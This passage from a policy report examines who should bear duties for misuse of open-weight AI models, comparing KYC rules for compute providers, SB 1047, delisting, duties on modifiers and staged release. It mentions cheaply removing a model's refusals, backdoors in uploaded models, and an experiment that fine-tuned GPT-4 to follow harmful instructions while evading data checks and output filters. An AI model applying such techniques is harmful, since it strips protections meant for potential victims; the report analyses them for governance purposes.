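| Modifier | Yes, unless someone else made the same change | Almost nothing | Often none | High if the change was deliberate and the release unrestricted |
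| Inference provider | Often, though the customer might go elsewhere | Low for testing the altered model; higher for filters and reviews | Paid for each request | High if it knew about the change or ignored warnings |
| Customer | Yes | Nothing | Any proceeds of the attack | Highest |

Profit is the weakest basis for assigning blame. At GLM-5.2's list price, a provider would earn only $46 from one of AISI's simulated 100-million-token attacks, which is little motive for helping a criminal. Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay for safeguards, because a provider earns money from all its customers and can spread the cost among them, while the hospital's patients bear the harm and gain nothing from the service.

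Cost and ability are both reasons to put the duty on the provider in this case, because it could have tested the altered model cheaply and declined to sell it. Fault is a reason to put the duty on the modifier, but a duty on an anonymous uploader will often go unenforced. The developer's responsibility depends on whether it tested what the model could do without refusals, since it could easily foresee that someone would remove them.

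If the customer had altered the model and loaded it onto a dedicated endpoint, the provider would have had no public model description to check and less reason for suspicion. If the customer had run it on private hardware, no provider could have intervened, and only the developer's decision before release could have made a difference. Duties on providers therefore cannot replace duties on developers when a few private users could cause severe harm.

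The proposals differ most over how much evidence should be enough to stop a release. The industry letter refers to demonstrated harms, Anthropic's draft refers to foreseeable ones, and Buytaert's test compares the model with what people can already use. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, waiting for demonstrated harm could mean acting only after an outbreak. Blocking a hacking model no stronger than those already available to download would achieve little, and duties on the modifier and the inference provider would be more useful.

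## Which rules have been proposed for each link of the supply chain?

The most detailed proposals for the middle of the chain concern companies that rent out processors, and most of these proposals target customers who train leading models. Proposals for inference providers, repositories and modifiers are newer and less detailed. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have put duties on developers and operators of large computing clusters. It would also have made developers responsible for modified copies of their models.

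### Identity checks for firms that rent out processors

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose rules, modeled on those in banking, that would require American cloud companies to verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The rules would apply above a threshold of computing power, which officials would keep revising so that it covered only customers training the most advanced models. Egan and Heim see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip.

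Such a threshold would miss the dangerous changes to open-weight models that take the least compute. Removing the refusals from a model of K3's size would take no more than about 10²⁰ FLOP. At peak 16-bit speed, one H100 could do that in 28 hours, and 32 of them, the number Hyperstack used to run K3, could do it in under an hour. Real training is slower, but the compute used would still fall below any threshold meant for leading developers.

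In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for raw computing services, on which customers run software of their own choosing. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run a customer identification programme and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce secretary would have set the technical definition of such a model later. The Commerce Department could also have restricted access to American cloud services, according to the National Law Review.

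Under this scope, the identity checks would have covered some ways of running open-weight models but probably not others. Someone who rents Hyperstack's machines to run K3 chooses the software, so the checks would have applied. A customer of a shared API uses a model that the provider has already set up, so the checks probably would not have applied. A dedicated endpoint that loads the customer's own weights is harder to classify, because weights may or may not count as software.

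The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected to the rule on privacy grounds in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. To identify foreign customers, a provider would have had to ask American customers for proof of their status. It would have had to store foreign customers' payment details, IP addresses and the time of every access. CDT also argued that the reports on AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from giving the government subscriber details without a subpoena or other legal process. An American rule requiring inference providers to report their customers would probably conflict with the same law.

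Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, called the identity checks an important step but advised the Bureau of Industry and Security to delay monitoring of AI training until allied countries adopted similar rules.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), then stalled. *Beyond the Binary* records that in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the proposal's AI provisions. The identity checks still have their legal basis, an order Trump signed in January 2021, but a tracking site's entry for the proposal lists no final rule.

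The remote-access rule of November 2026 introduced customer checks through export law instead. A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, or enough to run 23 copies of K3 in Hyperstack's configuration. The rule therefore limits who can rent large amounts of computing power, but it has little effect on what a small customer does with an open-weight model.

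The rule's enforcement method would be useful elsewhere. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, so the data centre loses access to the chips. The rule's legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity lay outside export controls, and that it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to change this.

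### Four jobs for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers secure AI systems against theft, keep records of who uses how much computing, verify customers and some properties of their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already do comparable jobs for governments when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases.

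The proposal covers customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues think a compute provider can probably use billing and hardware data it already has to tell training from inference and measure how much computing each job uses. Without access to the customer's code, it can't check what data went into a model or whether anyone ran a safety test. A firm renting out 32 chips could learn that a customer was running inference, but not that the model was a copy of K3 with its refusals removed.

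Some of the four jobs become less useful once a developer has published the weights. Protecting the weights from theft is then pointless, but the breaches that Dragos found show that customers' prompts still need protection. Records remain useful because investigators who trace an attack to a rented machine could learn who paid for it. The proposal's examples of enforcement include refusing to run an unlicensed model and shutting down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. The first would require a licensing law, and the second depends on someone noticing that the system is spreading.

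Heim and colleagues exclude companies that sell ready-made models from their definition, but note that the same four jobs could help if governments chose to regulate these companies. An inference provider could verify far better than a company that rents out processors, since it knows which model it runs and reads every request. Heim and colleagues worry most that customers would move to countries with weaker oversight. Moving is much easier for an inference customer than for a company training a leading model.

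### Minimum safeguards above a capability line

A rule for inference providers could require any firm that serves a sufficiently capable model to add a fixed set of safeguards, such as testing the exact version on sale, filtering for a few named harms, keeping a record of flagged requests, and being able to suspend accounts. The developer's framework closest to such a rule is by Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety. Its "yellow zone" covers models whose risks are tolerable only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take measures against them.

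When another company sells a closed model, a request already has to satisfy both the developer's rules and the platform's, as Ansari points out, and each may run its own filter. An open-weight model reaches the platform without the developer's layer of safeguards. A legal minimum would ensure that at least one layer exists.

A threshold is difficult to set because a model's test scores depend on how much computing the tester uses for each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters that matched o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, after researchers gave it a better way of using extra computing. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A workable threshold would therefore have to specify both a score and a limit on computing. If officials used a test such as AISI's simulated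 network attack, which K3 finished in one of ten attempts, the threshold could be finishing the attack within a set number of tokens. Tse and colleagues would also set the threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can alter open-weight models and nobody can withdraw them.

A regulator could enforce the rule by opening ordinary accounts, sending harmless imitations of forbidden requests and fining firms that answer them. The closest precedent is the EU's new ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, because a general-purpose system with reasonable safeguards can fall outside it. However, the ban does not set a capability threshold.

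The rule would weaken with time even if every provider obeyed it. If models that run on a gaming graphics card keep matching leading models within 6 to 12 months, a fixed threshold would soon cover models that anyone can run at home without a provider's filter. Officials would then have to raise the threshold every year or so, each time conceding that they could no longer control the older capability.

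### Protection from lawsuits in return for safeguards

Governments could also reward safeguards by giving firms that met a recognised standard legal protection if they were later sued over a customer's misuse. Participation would be voluntary, and courts would do the enforcing, because a firm would have to prove that it met the standard at the time. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed such a defence for AI developers certified by private bodies.

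Ohio has had a similar rule for data security since 2018, which gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against claims that poor security caused a data breach. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has a stricter version, under which a site avoids liability for what its users upload if it removes infringing material when notified and closes the accounts of repeat infringers.

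Protection from liability gives a firm little reason to meet the standard if it does not expect a lawsuit, and few victims can trace an attack to a provider. Lawmakers would first have to raise the risk of liability. Williams and colleagues mention one way to do this, a legal presumption that a party was responsible unless it shows otherwise. If lawmakers applied the presumption to providers that skipped the standard and gave the defence to those that met it, providers would have a reason to meet it.

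A certification standard could also be so easy that it protects careless firms. A provider could install a filter that blocks almost nothing, pass and be safer from lawsuits than before.

### Reporting incidents and delisting models

A developer that can't see how people use its model depends on others to report misuse. A reporting duty would require inference providers and product builders to notify the authorities, and ideally the developer too, when they learn of serious harm. Srikumar and colleagues include reporting channels among their 15 measures, and Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers should choose base models whose developers accept incident reports.

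The American duty to report child sexual abuse material is a close precedent. It applies only when a service knows of the material. Copying that trigger would keep the burden low, but providers that delete everything unread would escape the duty. A broader trigger, such as suspicion, could produce more reports than the authorities can handle. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, under rules that punish firms far more readily for missing a report than for filing a useless one.

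A delisting rule would require repositories to remove a modified model that a regulator had found dangerous. Hugging Face is the obvious firm to regulate. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes it as close to an "obligatory passage point" for people who run models locally, because it stores the files, helps convert them into usable formats and supplies them directly to the programs that run them. A delisted model would disappear from those programs' download menus as well as from the website.

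Models that break a hosting platform's content policies are harder to find than to remove. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle with both, and testing every upload for weakened safeguards would take a lot of computing. Automatic scanning can catch flaws such as hidden backdoors, which leave traces in a file, and *Beyond the Binary* credits Guardian, a scanner built into Hugging Face, with finding such vulnerabilities in thousands of models. Removing a model's refusals leaves no such traces, so someone has to run the model to detect the change.

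Under a notice-and-takedown rule like the one in copyright law, repositories would not have to search for the files themselves. A regulator or developer would identify a file, the repository would take it down, and the uploader could object. The uploader would need that right because security testers have legitimate uses for models that refuse less. Renamed copies would remain a problem. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights which base model a file came from, and developers can hide a marker in the weights, but Tse and colleagues concede that a determined uploader can defeat both methods. An American or European order also would not reach ModelScope, a Chinese repository.

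The UK has gone further in its Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, as Williams and colleagues note. Such a model's purpose is usually clear, so the offence is easier to define than one for a general model with its refusals removed.

### Duties on modifiers

Williams and colleagues sketch a law, meant as a last resort, that would apply mainly to people who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards. It would also cover modifiers who leave the safeguards intact but have other reasons to think their change could make the risk unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power.

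When registering, a modifier would have to describe the changes and their purpose. The modifier could prove that the risk remained acceptable by showing that the original developer's safety argument still held. Williams and colleagues would consider exempting modifiers if the original developer had proved that the model posed no unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

Because this approach tests for weakened safeguards, it is better suited than the EU's one-third rule to models whose refusals have been removed. The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most improvements made after training, such as adding tools or better prompts, helped more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Other measures they list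 include the amount of fine-tuning data, the size of the modifier's company and whether the developer's safety case still applies. Williams and colleagues combine specific tests with a general one because each measure is easy to game or poorly linked to risk on its own.

They also suggest starting the computing test at a high level, such as a tenth of the threshold that brings developers under regulation. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a tenth would be 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10,000 times what the fine-tune in the earlier example used. The safeguard test would still cover that fine-tune.

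The rule is most likely to miss models that have few safeguards to remove. K3 attempted the hacking tasks it was given even without modification, so someone who trained it further for hacking would not have removed a safeguard, and only the vaguer backstop would cover them. The word "knowingly" creates another gap, because a firm that never retests its fine-tuned model can truthfully say it didn't know the refusals were gone. A law could close this second gap by requiring commercial modifiers to run a refusal test before release.

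Aircraft rules are the closest precedent. In the United States, a company that makes a major change to an approved aircraft design needs separate approval for the change, even if it did not build the aircraft. But unlike a modified aircraft, which regulators can find at an airport, a modified AI model may come from an anonymous account.

#### When the modifier uses a provider's service

Williams and colleagues also list duties that would let developers control how their models are modified, such as vetting customers, capping fine-tuning at a tenth of the computing used to train the original model, and revoking access when someone trains a model on weapons data. These are impractical for a developer that has published its weights, but an inference provider that sells fine-tuning could carry them out, because it holds the copy being modified and sees the training data. Inspection would not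 catch everyone. In one experiment they describe, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions while evading both the checks on the training data and the filters on the model's answers.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Thinking Machines proposes starting with API access for a limited group, widening it to monitored public access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. Developers can also offer hosted fine-tuning as a step between API access and publication. Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker service train models on their own data while the company keeps the weights, monitors for misuse and can revoke access.

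Staged release gives defenders time to find and patch weaknesses before attackers have the model, and monitored public use shows how people try to misuse it while the developer can still respond. Thinking Machines compares this with privately telling a software company about a flaw so that it can release a fix before the public learns of it. Thinking Machines also sells the monitored services that customers would use in the meantime, so the cautious approach also benefits it financially.

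Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It said the model could be put to harmful as well as legitimate use, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access and its API. According to Tse and colleagues, it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. Whatever the reason for the delay, it had a comparable effect, because it let CAISI and AISI publish their test results before anyone could download the model.

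Another option is to let only approved people download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* points to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, where researchers need credentials to get access and must protect the data. Meta tried a looser version in February 2023, when it gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. Somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. Medical databases also leak, but one leaked copy of a model is enough to let anyone get it without approval.

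Developers have no agreed test for when they may move to the next stage of release. Thinking Machines itself lists the open questions, including what evidence should justify the next stage, what should halt it, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. A regulator could make staged release mandatory by requiring a minimum period of monitored access for models above a capability threshold. If a competitor published an equally capable model during that period, the delay would achieve little and the developer would still have lost customers.

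### SB 1047: one bill for several links

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, shows how a single law could distribute these duties. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

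The bill extended that duty of care to "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. Someone who modified a model became the developer of a new covered model only if they used at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP at a cost above $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for preventing critical harm. That developer would have had to anticipate, for example, someone removing the model's refusals with 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/300,000 of the compute threshold.

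Supporters of open models objected most to this rule, because they feared that nobody would publish weights if they could be held responsible for strangers' changes. Lawmakers softened it. In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so publishing weights did not in itself make compliance impossible. The final text also required "reasonable care" instead of the stricter "reasonable assurance". A developer that had tested its model with the refusals removed and found no serious danger would have had a good defence.

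The bill had a separate section for operators of computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and IP addresses, ask whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut off the computing. The section covered only clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A firm running K3 on 64 processors would have had no duties under the bill, which had no section for inference providers.

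The state's attorney general could have sued over violations. Where a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people used a model in high-risk settings. That objection is strong for open-weight models. K3 probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and an attack on one hospital would have been too small to count as a critical harm. SB 53, which Wiener got passed a year later, kept the reporting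 requirements for developers but dropped the duty for derivative models and the rules for computing clusters.

### Voluntary frameworks

Two voluntary schemes cover more of the chain than SB 1047 did. Writing for the Partnership on AI in 2024, Srikumar and colleagues listed 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to misuse. Ten are for prevention and only two for detection, which reflects how little anyone can see of how models are used after release. They give hosting services a role in moderating the models they host and withdrawing dangerous ones. They also note that hosting services that run models for users, including inference providers, have much the same powers as application developers, such as monitoring use.

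They distinguish reckless use from deliberate misuse because the two call for different measures. Better documentation helps a firm that would otherwise weaken a model's refusals by accident. It does not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, so for deliberate misuse they recommend public defences, such as biosecurity checks.

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 focuses on whether to release a model at all. The developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could absorb the damage, then places it in a green, yellow or red zone. Green models get a full release, yellow models get a restricted or staged release, and red models are not released until the developer has re-evaluated them. The framework has no formula for combining these four judgements, so two developers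 could put the same model in different zones.

Tse and colleagues also explain why they could not simply reuse their general safety framework. Its measures for yellow models were customer identity checks, filters and control over deployment, all of which assume that the developer still controls users' access to the model. They instead shift effort to training data before release and to platforms after it. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. This is understandable, since Z.ai publishes models that others can modify and would be helping to write the rule for its own liability.

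Neither scheme has inspectors or penalties. A court could still refer to them when judging whether a firm took reasonable care, and a legislature could protect firms from lawsuits if they comply with specified parts of the schemes.

### Which proposals fit together

| Proposal | Who bears the duty | Trigger | Enforcement | Closest precedent | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC for compute | Cloud companies | Computing above a threshold | Cutting off access | Bank identity checks | Misses cheap changes to open models |
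| 2024 US cloud rule | US cloud firms and foreign resellers | Foreign customers; their training of large models | Commerce Department restricts access | Bank identity checks | Conflict with privacy law; no final rule |
| Four jobs for compute providers | Firms renting out computing | Very large workloads | Refusing or ending service | Airline security rules | Cannot see what a model is answering |
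| Minimum safeguards | Inference providers | Serving a model above a capability line | Test accounts and fines | EU ban on certain sexual images | Customers move; the line goes out of date |
| Conditional protection | Firms that opt in | A lawsuit | Courts | Ohio's data-breach defence | Little value while lawsuits are rare |
| Incident reporting | Providers and product builders | Knowledge of serious harm | Fines | Reports of child abuse material | No logs, or too many reports |
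| Delisting | Repositories | Notice from a regulator | Fines or loss of legal protection | Copyright takedowns | Renamed copies and foreign sites |
| Duties on modifiers | Those who knowingly weaken safeguards | A significant change to a regulated model | Registration and proof of acceptable risk | Approval of aircraft changes | Anonymous uploaders; models with no safeguards to remove |
| Staged release | Developers | A potentially dangerous model | Mostly voluntary so far | Private disclosure of software flaws | Leaks; no agreed criteria |
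| SB 1047 | Developers and large clusters | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; cluster size | State attorney general | None covering the whole chain | Thresholds too high; vetoed |

Several of these proposals strengthen one another. Minimum safeguards and conditional protection can share one standard, with fines for firms that fall below it and a legal defence for those that meet it. An incident report can supply the evidence for a delisting notice. The same notice could go to inference providers, so that they would stop selling the model when Hugging Face removed it. Staged release would work better if providers had safeguards in place by the day the weights came out, because most users of a model as large as K3 will reach it through a provider.

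Detailed reporting also conflicts with zero data retention, and in the United States perhaps with the Stored Communications Act, so a lawmaker who wants both privacy and reports would have to limit the reports to counts or flagged requests. China's proposed export controls would complicate staged release by Chinese developers, because they would restrict giving weights to one foreign partner more strictly than publishing them. Z.ai would find it easier to give foreign testers access through its API than to send them the weights.

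The rule for modifiers covers only changes to a regulated model, so it depends on the rule for developers. If the threshold for regulation is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, as in SB 53, K3 is probably not covered, and anyone could remove its safeguards without registering. If the threshold is 10²⁵, as in the EU, K3 is very probably covered. A capability threshold would avoid the need to estimate training compute and could apply to developers, modifiers and inference providers, provided that somebody tests each important model soon after its release.
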